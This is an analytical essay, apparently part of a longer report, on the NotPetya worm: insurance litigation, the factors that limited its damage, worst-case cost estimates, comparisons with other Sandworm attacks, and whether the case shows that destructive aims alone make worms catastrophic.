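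### Who paid

Shareholders of the affected companies bore much of the direct cost. Some companies claimed on their insurance, but insurers argued that they did not have to pay for an act of war. Crosignani and colleagues overgeneralized in their 2020 draft when they wrote that most of the companies had suitable insurance and that insurers had refused to pay. Merck received some insurance money in 2017, and FedEx told investors that it had no insurance covering the attack.

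Mondelez had a property policy from Zurich American that covered damage to data and software, including damage from malicious code. It claimed more than $100 million. Zurich refused to pay in 2018, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The American and British governments had already blamed the Russian military for the attack, which strengthened the insurers' case against the victims. Mondelez sued in Illinois, and the two companies settled on undisclosed terms in October 2022, before any court had ruled on whether the exclusion applied.

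Merck's property insurers relied on a similar exclusion, and Merck sued them in New Jersey. In December 2021 a judge held that Merck could reasonably have understood the exclusion to mean traditional warfare. He noted that insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks and had not changed the wording to exclude them. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. It held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, and that a cyberattack on a company outside any fighting did not qualify, even if a hostile government was behind it. The remaining insurers appealed to the state's supreme court but settled in January 2024, shortly before the hearing. The terms are secret, so it is not publicly known how much of the $1.4 billion Merck recovered.

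The courts were interpreting a contract, so their rulings depended on what a policyholder could expect the words to mean. The rulings are not evidence of what Russia intended.

The law firm DLA Piper also sued its insurer, Hiscox, over a claim worth several million pounds. Many of these disputes arose because companies claimed under ordinary property policies written without much thought about malicious software. Lloyd's of London, the largest market for specialist insurance, responded in 2019 by telling its insurers to state plainly whether each policy covered cyberattacks, beginning with property policies in 2020.

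In August 2022 Lloyd's went further, requiring new and renewed cyber policies from 31 March 2023 to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers also had to set out how they would decide which state was responsible, and make clear in each policy whether the exclusion extends to computers outside the country under attack. NotPetya's effect on Ukraine's government and banks might well count as serious impairment. For a foreign company infected through a Ukrainian branch, much would depend on how its policy treated computers outside Ukraine.

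## Why the damage stopped, and how much worse it could have been

Four things kept the cost of NotPetya to billions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions: choices the attackers made, a side effect of the program's design, the victims' defences, and luck. Some of these can be relied on more than others in a future attack, because a company can keep its own backups but can't control whether the next attacker starts, as this one did, with one country's tax software.

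### The attackers' choices

The attackers delivered NotPetya through M.E.Doc and wrote it to look for new machines only on networks it was already in. An organisation with no connection to any M.E.Doc customer was therefore safe, even if it maintained its computers badly.

Many such organisations were vulnerable. The security company Kryptos Logic was still collecting traffic from WannaCry, which used the same Windows flaw. The company's *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017) reported well over 10 million blocked infection attempts and concluded that a great many machines worldwide still lacked Microsoft's patch. One machine may account for several attempts, but even a small fraction of that total would far exceed the 20,000 infections Microsoft counted for NotPetya. Those machines escaped because NotPetya made no attempt to spread to them.

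MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017) describes one kind of badly configured network from which NotPetya might have escaped. Marcus Hutchins, the Kryptos Logic researcher who wrote it and had found WannaCry's kill switch, had not tested the theory.

The attackers also distributed NotPetya for just over three hours, so it reached only customers whose computers checked for an update in that time. Even the highest estimate of its victims, the 7,000 companies that Maersk's chief executive mentioned, is less than 2 percent of M.E.Doc's 400,000 customers. The attackers may have stopped to cover their tracks rather than to limit the damage.

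### Machines that could no longer spread it

Each copy of NotPetya spread for 10 to 60 minutes, until the infected computer restarted. The computer then showed the ransom screen instead of running Windows, so it could not infect others.

This did little to protect a large company whose administrators' passwords NotPetya had stolen. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya entered Merck through one server in Ukraine and infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. The final total was over 40,000, so roughly half the machines were infected before even the shortest timer could run out.

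The restart could matter more where NotPetya had no password that worked on other machines. In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released it ten times on a closed network of 50 virtual Windows 7 machines, where the passwords it found did not work on the other machines. It took more than 20 minutes to infect a second machine, then infected another about every five seconds. On average, all 50 were infected after 24 minutes. The first machine infected all the others itself, because it finished before any of them could start spreading the malware. WannaCry took 14 minutes on the same network, and newly infected machines helped spread it.

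A copy that restarted its computer after ten minutes would have infected no others on that network. The experiment also suggests that NotPetya spread quickly at Merck because of stolen passwords rather than the leaked exploits.

The restart had a greater effect on how long the outbreak lasted. Hutchins noted in late June that WannaCry was still spreading, though the kill switch kept it from doing harm. NotPetya left few working copies to spread. Hutchins expected little risk of new infections more than an hour after the attack. This was slightly too optimistic, because he assumed that everyone had received the program at once. The outbreak could last as long as the attackers kept distributing the program, plus the time it took the last copies to stop spreading. Kryptos Logic found that new infections had almost stopped by the next day.

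This limit may have been deliberate or a side effect. According to the trade publication Security MEA, Microsoft thought NotPetya's reach was limited by design, because the program restricted its own time to spread. But the makers needed a restart to begin encrypting the disk's index, and delaying it by up to an hour gave NotPetya more time to spread than an immediate restart would have. They may have been balancing spread against damage, without particularly wanting to limit its reach.

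### What the defenders contributed

Symantec's researchers told eWeek that NotPetya's method of spreading had limited the outbreak, and so had the Windows patch, which most computers already had. Companies had had six weeks' warning, since the WannaCry attack, to install it. But Symantec had seen only part of the outbreak. By the next morning it knew of fewer than 150 affected organisations in Ukraine, where more than 1,500 victims eventually went to the police. Patches also made little difference wherever NotPetya had an administrator's password.

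Newer versions of Windows had more protection. Microsoft's *A worthy upgrade* lists Windows 10 features that could block M.E.Doc's corrupted updater, protect passwords held in memory or stop NotPetya's start-up code from loading. The article was meant to persuade customers to upgrade, and it does not count the machines these features saved. Microsoft's finding that most infected machines ran Windows 7 gives the article's case some support.

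The evidence for separated networks is better, though indirect. FedEx bought TNT Express in May 2016. More than a year later, FedEx (2017) told investors that the attack had hit TNT's operations worldwide but none of FedEx's other companies. Maersk's *Cyber attack update* (2017), issued the day after the attack, listed seven businesses whose operations were unaffected, including its oil, drilling, tanker and towage companies. Neither group said why these businesses escaped. Separate networks are the most likely reason, since patches alone would not have protected them. If so, FedEx benefited from not having finished merging TNT's systems with its own.

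Disconnection came too late for the worst-hit companies. At Merck, nobody could have noticed the attack, understood it and unplugged a worldwide network in 90 seconds. The Ukrainian post office lost 70 percent of its computers despite trying to shut them down, according to Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, which Halstead and Righetti cite. Disconnecting worked better for organisations that acted before NotPetya had spread through their networks, such as Ukraine's health ministry.

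Other defences limited the damage once a network was infected. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, and its staff did much of their work by hand. FedEx moved some of TNT's parcels through its own network. The Russian oil company Rosneft switched to a reserve control system and kept producing, according to its statement in Offshore Engineer's *Rosneft, Maersk hit by Petya cyber attack*.

Maersk also had help from MSC, a rival container line that shared routes with it and was working normally. On 28 June, MSC (2017) said the two companies were looking for other ways to exchange cargo lists and loading plans, and were ready to divert ships from closed terminals.

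### The raid on M.E.Doc

Ukrainian police raided M.E.Doc's offices on 4 July 2017, a week after the outbreak. AP's *Ukrainian police seize software company's servers, block second attack* (2017) described the raid as heavily armed. Arsen Avakov, the interior minister, said police had interrupted a second attack. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cyber police, SBU, prosecutors prevent new Petya malware attack* (2017), he wrote on Facebook that M.E.Doc's servers had begun sending out the malware at 1:40 p.m., that the attack was due to peak at 4 p.m., and that police had blocked it before 3 p.m.

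A police spokesman gave the same account in Reuters' *Police seize servers of Ukrainian software firm after cyber attack*. His statement does not independently confirm it, because the police answer to Avakov's ministry. None of these reports names a victim of the second attack or cites an outside analyst who had seen its code. NotPetya had crippled large companies within minutes on 27 June, so a similar attack lasting over an hour should have left some trace. But many customers had probably disconnected M.E.Doc before the second attack, and others had no working computers left to infect.

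The raid came days after NotPetya had stopped spreading, so it did not end the first outbreak. But the backdoor in M.E.Doc received commands only through the company's update server, so by seizing that server the police cut the attackers off from every customer who still had the backdoor. If Avakov was right about the second attack, the attackers wanted to do more damage, and the police deserve some credit for limiting it.

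### How much was luck

The best-known piece of luck is the power cut in West Africa that preserved a copy of Maersk's directory and shortened its recovery. This was less unlikely than it sounds, because Maersk had about 150 domain controllers around the world. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one in a hundred chance of being offline when NotPetya struck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would be offline is then 78 percent. If each had only a one in a thousand chance, it falls to 14 percent. A company with two or three controllers in one building could not expect to be saved this way.

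Maersk also had bad luck. An administrator had worked on its M.E.Doc server the day before the attack, and NotPetya stole a login there that gave access to the whole network. If the administrator had done that work a week later, NotPetya might have found no such password. Heritage Valley, the American hospital group, was unlucky to be connected to an infected organisation. Chance affected who suffered and for how long, but it is hard to argue that it reduced the total damage.

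### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how these limits combine. It is an illustration and not a model that anyone has tested:

machines lost = networks entered × machines per network × share of those machines reachable

If we assume one network entered, the 45,000 PCs that Maersk rebuilt, and a reachable share of 100 percent, the result is 45,000. A second hypothetical case divides the same PCs into equal groups, each sealed off from the rest. Maersk had 574 offices in 130 countries.

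| How the network is divided | Share reachable from one entry point | PCs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 45,000 |
| Ten regions | 10% | 4,500 |
| 130 countries | 0.8% | about 350 |
| 574 offices | 0.2% | about 80 |

Maersk's offices were not all the same size. The one in Copenhagen had 3,492 computers, so an infection that began there would have been serious even with every office sealed. Maersk also could not have sealed its offices completely, because they shared booking systems and a directory. If NotPetya had still reached one office in ten, the loss would have been around 4,500 PCs. Even so, the table supports the view of Steinberg and colleagues that dividing the network would have contained much of the damage. Banks guessed that 400 or 500 machines would have been affected if nobody had held permanent administrator rights. This is close to the figure for separate countries,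 although he was thinking of a different precaution.

If NotPetya had destroyed only 80 PCs in Odesa, Maersk's domain controllers elsewhere would have survived and the ports would have stayed open. The cost per destroyed machine would therefore have been lower too, so the number of machines spared understates how much Maersk would have gained.

Maersk could change only the share of its computers that the worm could reach. The attackers largely determined how many networks the worm entered, and that number has the most room to grow. A thousand networks the size of Maersk's would have meant 45 million PCs. Few organisations are that large, but a worm that could spread from one organisation to another could have entered hundreds of thousands of smaller ones.

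### The hundred-billion-dollar estimate

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of NotPetya or WannaCry, released in 2017, would have done damage on the order of $100 billion, ten times their figure for the real NotPetya. They made three rough extrapolations and compared them with scenarios that Lloyd's, the insurance market, published in 2019.

The estimate starts from WannaCry, which infected about 230,000 computers in the seven hours before Hutchins activated its kill switch, with the number doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. It assumes that the doubling continued, that nobody had installed the patch, and that every new infection cost as much as the earlier ones. On those assumptions, another six hours would have brought the total to 8 million computers and $66 billion. If the worm had instead spread for another 13 hours, it would have infected every vulnerable computer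 in the world, about 400 million, at a cost of almost $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti consider the upper end too high. The estimated cost grows about sixtyfold between the sixth and thirteenth hours, so it depends mostly on how long the worm is assumed to keep spreading.

The second extrapolation applies the Ukrainian finance minister's estimate, that NotPetya cost his country 0.5 percent of its output, to the whole world, which gives $408 billion. This relies on the minister's estimate being right and on other countries being as exposed as Ukraine. But M.E.Doc, a tax program, gave the attackers a direct route into a large share of Ukrainian businesses, and no tax program has that reach worldwide.

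Halstead and Righetti based their third estimate on a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya had wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. They applied the resulting 5 percent to the world's 2 billion computers, which gives 100 million, and assumed that each would cost $500 to replace. They report a total of $25 billion, but those numbers multiply to $50 billion. They consider the estimate too low because it leaves out all lost business. Other errors raise it, since the official's share was probably far too large and Maersk returned laptops to its staff with clean disks instead of replacing them all.

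Lloyd's described a hypothetical ransomware program that arrives by email, spreads through a company and then sends itself to the company's contacts. In its three scenarios, the program reaches between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and costs $85 billion, $159 billion or $193 billion. It encrypts about 30 million computers in the mildest scenario, and Halstead and Righetti infer about 73 million for the most severe. Most of the cost is lost production and sales, and Lloyd's put the cost of cleaning a computer at only $350.

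Lloyd's described these scenarios as unlikely but plausible. It assumed that a typical infected company would lose about 15 percent of its computers, and experts told it that a worm could not spread far beyond 40 percent. NotPetya far exceeded that at Oshchadbank. Halstead and Righetti also could not tell how Lloyd's had estimated how long the outages would last.

The damage estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost per machine. Lloyd's totals work out at about $2,700 per infected computer, but the WannaCry extrapolation uses almost $9,000. At Lloyd's rate, the 8 million infections projected after six more hours would have cost about $22 billion instead of $66 billion.

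Halstead and Righetti use judgment rather than a formula to get from these results to $100 billion. They first reason that defenders would have had time to disconnect and patch their machines, and that a worm slows down as it runs out of new targets, so they find totals above $200 billion less plausible. They then argue that damage would grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds less damage, and a method for cleaning one machine works on a million. They conclude that totals above $100 billion are less plausible too, but call this a subjective guess.

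Halstead and Righetti read the Lloyd's scenarios as showing that damage could approach $100 billion but not go much higher, though two of the three scenarios are well above that. Their estimate therefore supports a range from tens of billions to a few hundred billion dollars, with $100 billion as a reasonable middle. Weaver and Paxson's 2004 suggestion of $50 billion falls in the same range, but it was also speculative. For a worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a lower bound of $10 billion and a rough upper bound of $150 billion. They think better detection and newer versions of Windows have made such damage harder to achieve since 2017, so they don't mean these figures to suggest that the danger has grown.

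### Would the worst case have been bounded?

The worst case would probably have been small relative to the world economy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.12 percent of world output in 2017, or 11 hours of production. The costliest Lloyd's scenario is almost a quarter of a percent, and the extrapolation from Ukraine's output gives half a percent. Only the $4 trillion figure, nearly 5 percent of output, would have been comparable to a severe global recession, and it would have required defenders to do nothing for 13 hours.

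The infections would also have stopped, because only about a fifth of the world's computers ran a version of Windows that WannaCry could infect, and companies would have disconnected their computers as the news spread.

It is less certain that the economic losses would have stopped growing. After NotPetya, customers with several suppliers could switch to another, and those short of cash could borrow from banks that were still working. A shipper could book with MSC while Maersk was down. In a worst case, MSC and the shipper's bank might have been down in the same week. Halstead and Righetti adjust for reasons why each further infection might do less harm, but they don't account for this loss of alternatives, which might increase the harm.

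The Lloyd's model does not seem to capture the effect of alternative suppliers becoming scarce either. Lloyd's calculated the losses passed on to other businesses as a proportion of each industry's direct losses. These come to about 45 percent of direct losses in all three scenarios, although the most severe has more than twice as many infected companies as the mildest. Scarcity should have raised that share.

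Rebuilding would have been slower than after NotPetya, but perhaps still feasible. Maersk had up to 600 people at its recovery centre and took about two months to rebuild 45,000 PCs and the systems behind them. At that rate, rebuilding the 30 million computers in the mildest Lloyd's scenario in two months would take about 400,000 people, or fewer than two for each infected company. The most severe scenario would take almost a million. These estimates are rough because Maersk also had staff working in its offices around the world.

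Specialist help would have been the harder problem. Maersk had plenty of it, but if a quarter of a million companies had asked for it at once, most would have had to manage without. Even TNT, which FedEx owned, needed weeks to recover. FedEx said in its next quarterly results that it had restored substantially all of TNT's critical operational systems. A small firm with no IT staff and no offline backup might not have recovered its records at all. Most large companies would probably have been working normally again within months, but many small ones might not have survived that long.

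The possible damage also depends heavily on how far the economy relies on Windows networks, which none of these estimates measures directly. The share of computers running Windows is a poor guide to this reliance. Maersk's New Jersey terminal had to close when its computers failed, although the trucks and ships still worked, but Rosneft kept pumping oil and Ukraine's power companies apparently kept supplying electricity. If electricity, telephones and most banks had kept working, the damage from even a $100 billion worm would probably have been limited. If several of them had failed together for weeks, companies would have had to rebuild without the services they needed, and neither the Lloyd's scenarios nor NotPetya's record shows how long that would have taken.

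## How other Russian state attacks compare

Sandworm, the GRU unit that released NotPetya, has also attacked electricity and telephone networks directly. Its other operations can be roughly compared with NotPetya because the attacker was the same, though the targets and methods differed.

| Attack | Target and method | Duration | Damage | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity companies; hackers worked the controls by hand | One to six hours | About 230,000 customers lost power | Sandworm |
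| Power cut, December 2016 | A substation near Kyiv; automated program | 75 minutes | 203 megawatts lost | Sandworm |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | M.E.Doc customers; worm | Weeks to months | Probably several billion dollars | Sandworm |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | Visitors to hacked websites; false software update | Brief | About 200 targets, mostly in Russia | Sandworm |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | Winter Olympics in South Korea; self-spreading wiper | About 12 hours | Wi-Fi, website and ticketing failed | Sandworm |
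| Viasat, February 2022 | Satellite internet; destructive commands to modems | Weeks for some users | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Russia |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Ukraine's largest mobile operator; hackers wiped its servers | About a week | 24 million subscribers cut off | Sandworm, according to Ukraine |
| Grain company, September 2025 | One Ukrainian firm; wiper | Not published | Not published | Sandworm, according to ESET |
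| Polish energy, December 2025 | Wind and solar farms, heating plants, a manufacturer; mostly wipers and sabotaged controllers | Hours at one plant | No customer lost heat or power | Disputed |

### Power, the Olympics and telephones

Sandworm took 19 months to prepare the 2015 power cut in Ukraine, according to Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which is based partly on interviews with Ukrainian security experts. The hackers emailed electricity company staff a document about the country's railways, which someone opened. They needed five months to get from the office network to the control systems and another 14 to learn how to use them. They then disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls and deleted data to slow the repairs. Staff restored the power by switching to manual control.

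For the 2016 attack, Sandworm spent another year developing a program that could operate substation equipment by itself. The program was also meant to disable the equipment's protective relays, which could have caused lasting physical damage. But the hackers missed that the relays needed network addresses in reverse order, so the commands failed and the attack ended sooner than the less ambitious one before it.

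Olympic Destroyer was the attack most like NotPetya. It stole passwords, used them to copy itself to other machines on the network and then wiped data. It struck during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, and the organisers' technicians had most services working again by the next morning.

A series of wipers accompanied Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, not all of them from Sandworm. The American government blamed the January attack with WhisperGate, a wiper disguised as ransomware, on a different GRU unit, 29155. Researchers mostly attribute HermeticWiper, released the day before the invasion, to Sandworm. It came with a worm that could spread it only within a local network, and ESET counted hundreds of infected machines.

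The attack on Viasat began about an hour before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The hackers broke into the network used to manage customers' modems. That network already reached every modem they wanted to disable, so they did not need a worm. The attack still caused harm across borders, as a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept turning. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia that May without naming a unit. The program that wiped the modems had similarities to earlier Sandworm software, so Sandworm is a likely culprit, though this is less certain than it is for NotPetya.

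The hackers had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May 2023, a Ukrainian security official told Reuters. They wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs. Kyivstar's parent company expected to lose about $95 million in revenue, mainly from compensating customers. That figure excludes the outage's cost to everyone who could not make a call, but even several times that amount would be less than NotPetya's likely cost in Ukraine alone.

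Sandworm does not always break into its targets itself. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*, reports ESET's finding that a Russian-aligned espionage group got into the grain company with a phishing email in July 2025. ESET believes the group then handed its access to Sandworm, which wiped the company's data two months later.

### Who attacked Poland

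On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, found that the farms' firewalls accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication, and that much of the equipment behind them still had its default passwords. The hackers ruined controllers, so grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

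A second heating plant, serving 50,000 people, briefly lost a steam turbine the same morning. Staff assumed that contractors working there had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traced the fault to hackers who had come in from a wind farm through a private mobile network that both sites used.

Paganini (2026) reported in *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid* that ESET attributed the main attack to Sandworm with "medium confidence" because the wiper resembled the group's earlier ones. The industrial security company Dragos agreed. CERT Polska thought the resemblance was too general and relied instead on the servers and routers the hackers had used, which largely overlapped with those of a group called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) notes that analysts link this group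 to Center 16 of the FSB, a Russian security service separate from the GRU.

Britain and the EU blamed the FSB's Center 16 in July 2026. Their conclusion fits the technical evidence about the servers, and they may also have had secret intelligence, so the FSB is the more likely culprit. But ComplexDiscovery notes that ESET had seen only the wiper and had said someone else might have done the initial break-in. A handover like the one at the grain company would reconcile the two findings. CERT Polska could not say whether Sandworm had taken part.

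Governments also described the danger differently from the investigators. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026) says the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* (2026) refers to heating, not electricity, for half a million people, which matches the number of customers at the larger plant. CERT Polska found that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid.

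### What the set can show

Every operation in the table had a purpose, and in most of them the attackers chose which organisation to harm. NotPetya did by far the most economic damage, though its makers had less control over it than the attackers had in almost any of the other operations. Sandworm's more careful attacks on power stations caused outages that lasted hours. In this small group, the more precisely targeted attacks did not do more damage.

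The comparison is seriously limited because nine attacks are too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the target, the year or the victims' defences, and because the attackers' aims are secret. Some analysts think the 2016 power cut was a test of the program, in which case its short duration was not a failure. Maschmeyer doubts this, since using a weapon lets future victims find and fix the weakness it exploits. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told him that staging an entire attack just as a test would be "extraordinarily weird".

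The set mostly leaves out attacks that failed or that nobody recognised. For example, the second Polish plant reported its stopped turbine only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of the other attacks that day. The effects of attacks are even harder to isolate in wartime Ukraine, where Sandworm cut power again in October 2022 during a wave of Russian missile strikes on the same grid.

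### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that most of these operations achieved so little because hacking is a form of subversion, the secret use of an opponent's own systems against it. While a bomb has the same explosive force even if the victim knows it is coming, a hacking operation can fail once it is discovered, because the victim can delete the malware and fix the flaw.

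Such an attacker wants speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting work to producing an effect. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers both the hacked system and the effects of the attack. Maschmeyer argues that improving any one of these usually worsens the others. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, which leads to mistakes. Attacking more machines gives more people a chance to notice, and a program that spreads by itself may reach machines the attacker didn't mean to hit. Keeping the effects under control takes longer and usually means choosing fewer or less sensitive targets.

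He tested this on five attacks on Ukraine: an attempt to disrupt the 2014 election, which he attributes to other GRU hackers, and Sandworm's four operations of 2015 to 2017. By his count, NotPetya took six months to prepare, much less time than either power cut, and reached far more victims. That speed and reach left its makers with less control. He quotes ESET's judgement that they had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". ESET inferred this from how the outbreak went, so it is an informed guess about what the makers expected.

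Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites a clean M.E.Doc update that surprised the attackers as a sign that they could not predict NotPetya's spread, but ESET was describing the May update that spoiled their earlier XData attack. The six-month figure also excludes the work that others had put into the leaked exploits and the original Petya.

BadRabbit is Maschmeyer's example of gaining control by taking more time. It used much of NotPetya's code, but victims had to install it themselves through a false Flash Player update, and its encryption was reversible. Maschmeyer says Sandworm spent 12 months on it and was correcting earlier mistakes. But he also says the work began in September 2016, nine months before NotPetya's release, so Sandworm cannot have spent most of that time applying lessons from NotPetya. He says BadRabbit did not spread automatically, but it could spread inside a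 network once someone had installed it.

The trade-off between scale and control is still convincing, because an attacker who releases a worm has to decide in advance what it will do on networks nobody has studied. The claim about speed is weaker, because it depends on five start dates that outsiders estimated from the first traces they found.

### What NotPetya gained for Russia

Maschmeyer considers NotPetya the only one of the five attacks with measurable value to Russia. He says it cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of its output and had a significant effect on the balance of power. The percentage appears to be the finance minister's rough estimate again, so "measurable" is too strong. But even if the true figure was half that, Ukraine lost a much larger share of its output than Russia lost through infections at its own companies.

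He weighs this gain against American sanctions, international condemnation and the indictment. He also thinks that NotPetya did not advance Russia's larger aim of keeping Ukraine out of the West's orbit. Ukraine "maintained its pro-EU course", and its association agreement with the EU came fully into force that September. The harm to Russia is as hard to measure as the gain, because the American sanctions of March 2018 also punished Russia for interfering in the 2016 election.

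Maschmeyer argues against scholars who expect more from such operations. As he summarises them, Richard Harknett and Max Smeets think that cyber campaigns can alter the balance of power without military force, and Michael Warner suggests that computers may have solved covert action's old problem of reaching enough targets. NotPetya is better evidence for Warner's view than for Harknett and Smeets's. A small team reached organisations in 65 countries, but it is hard to name anything the attack enabled Russia to do.

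Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who had worked on cyber policy in the White House, replies to Maschmeyer in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). He accepts the trade-offs but thinks Maschmeyer concludes too much from them. He argues that single attacks on single targets are the least important kind, and that attacks that reach many targets at once have more potential. He notes that Maschmeyer's most successful examples, NotPetya and Viasat, both reached many targets. He adds that many small attacks may have a cumulative effect that studying them one by one will miss.

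Healey observed in 2013 that cyberattacks had been either widespread or lasting, but never both. NotPetya came close to being an exception, causing weeks of outages in many countries.

Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answers that a larger attack is not necessarily more valuable, because it is harder to control. He asks what goal Russia would serve by shutting down the internet, other than causing mayhem. This is a good argument about states, which usually have specific goals and networks of their own to lose. It would not apply to an attacker who wanted mayhem and might consider a worm that escaped control a success.

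Later events partly support both Maschmeyer and Healey. Maschmeyer wrote in 2021 that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine and gone back to spying, but the wiper attacks of 2022 proved him wrong. Those attacks and the one on Kyivstar support Healey's advice to look at campaigns as a whole. But none of them seems to have changed the course of the war. According to a Lawfare review, Maschmeyer's later book, *Subversion*, concludes that hacking is often less effective than older methods such as planting agents.

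### Why no comparable worm has followed

No state is known to have released a worm since 2017 that did nearly as much damage as NotPetya. States have continued to use self-spreading code, including in BadRabbit, Olympic Destroyer and HermeticWiper's companion, but there has not been another destructive worm that entered thousands of organisations its makers had not chosen as targets.

Part of the reason no attack like NotPetya has followed may be that it was always unusual. Stuxnet, an earlier state worm, had a single narrow target. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of Sandworm's major operations would turn out like NotPetya. The chance of seeing none in the next ten would be about 35 percent, so the lack of another one so far would need no special explanation.

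BadRabbit is evidence against fear of damage at home as the explanation, though NotPetya's Russian victims make that explanation plausible. BadRabbit came only four months after NotPetya, and about 65 percent of its victims were in Russia. Either the unit did not much mind damage in Russia, or it had again failed to control who was hit.

Russia may also be showing restraint towards the West. Healey suggested that states had held back in calmer times and that Russia might take greater risks after invading Ukraine. Russia did attack more often, and its hackers have apparently become willing to do physical harm abroad. Groups linked to Moscow have attacked Western waterworks, factories and food companies, bursting pipes, spoiling food and starting fires, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories, utilities* (2026), a summary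 of a Bloomberg investigation. But these attacks hit particular sites, and Russia may still avoid releasing a worm for fear of provoking NATO, though no public document shows that it does.

Better defence explains some of the difference. Most companies have fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and security software stopped the wiper at the large Polish heating plant. But default passwords were still common at the Polish wind and solar farms, and attackers could still get in through software suppliers. Healey notes that Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations through SolarWinds, an American software company, in an operation discovered in 2020. It used that access to spy on just over a hundred of them, and would have lost the access if it had wiped all 18,000.

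The best-supported explanation is a change of method, as the attack on the large heating plant illustrates. The hackers had gained control of the plant's Windows directory. From a domain controller, they added an instruction to run the wiper to the settings it sends to every computer. They used the same technique at the manufacturer with a different wiper, which was programmed not to run on a domain controller, presumably so that the instruction would keep going out. They could have wiped the heating plant's whole organisation, as NotPetya did to its victims, if security software had not intervened, and they would not have released anything that might spread to another organisation.

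An attacker who already controls a network therefore gains little from a worm. A worm can still get into organisations the attacker hasn't chosen or studied, but that is of little use to an army that wants to disable a particular phone company or power station.

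## Whether NotPetya refutes the explanation from missing aims

The no-aims explanation has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, past worms did limited damage mainly because they lacked destructive aims, so a worm made to do harm would have been a catastrophe. In the weak version, aims are one influence on the damage, along with the makers' skill, the victims' defences and capacity to rebuild, and luck.

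If the strong version is right, we can learn very little about systems with goals from the history of worms, because such systems would lack the one restraint that mattered. We can learn a fair amount if the weak version is right, because separate networks and offline backups would obstruct a worm whether or not it had a goal.

NotPetya counts against the strong version. Its makers wanted to do damage, had the skill to do it, and gave the program a payload that left most victims unable to recover their machines. Yet the infections stopped within about a day, the cost was a tiny fraction of world output, and the large companies it hit were mostly working normally within months. The weak version fits these facts better, since it allows that the makers' aims made the worm unusually costly while other things still limited the damage.

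### Objections and replies

A defender of the strong version can answer that NotPetya's makers never wanted a catastrophe, and this objection succeeds for the world outside Ukraine. The makers aimed at Ukraine and apparently did not mind some harm elsewhere, but accepting some harm is different from wanting as much as possible. Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which a state released a worm to cause broad global destruction, so the strong version has not been properly tested.

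The explanation is weaker inside Ukraine, where the attackers did want widespread damage. According to Halstead and Righetti, 80 percent of the country's firms used M.E.Doc, so the attackers had a way into much of the economy. The economy still grew that year. But the attackers stopped distributing the program after about three hours, so they may not have done all the harm they could. Also, nobody has properly recorded how small Ukrainian firms fared.

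Another objection is that the goal was the officers' and not the program's. Even so, the claim that past worms stayed within limits because neither they nor their makers had destructive goals is wrong about NotPetya, because its makers had one. The objection is a good reason for caution about systems that pursue goals themselves, since they might try new methods or return after a clean-up. Those abilities would not always add damage, though, because a program that pursued the officers' goal would have spared Rosneft.

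NotPetya was also plausibly the most expensive worm on record, as one would expect if aims matter. WannaCry is a rough comparison, because it came out six weeks earlier and used the same leaked exploit, but its makers apparently wanted money. By Halstead and Righetti's cost ranges, NotPetya may have cost ten times as much as WannaCry or no more at all. Any difference is partly due to NotPetya's use of stolen passwords and its direct route into companies, so the makers' aims can explain at most part of it.

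If WannaCry's makers had left out the kill switch, the worm might have done more damage than NotPetya, even though it was written for money and NotPetya was written for destruction.

NotPetya is also a single case. It would refute the strong version only if that version meant that every destructive worm with NotPetya's reach must end in catastrophe, and few people would put it so rigidly. If the claim is that catastrophe is likely, one case of bounded damage just makes the claim less probable.

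A method that Freitas-Groff applies to threatening inventions gives an idea of how much less. He starts from a standard prior, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which has an average estimated disaster rate of one half. After *n* cases without a disaster, the average falls to 0.5 / (*n* + 1). For worms, the method gives a 25 percent chance that the next one will be catastrophic if NotPetya is the only relevant case, and about 3 percent if all 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017 are counted.

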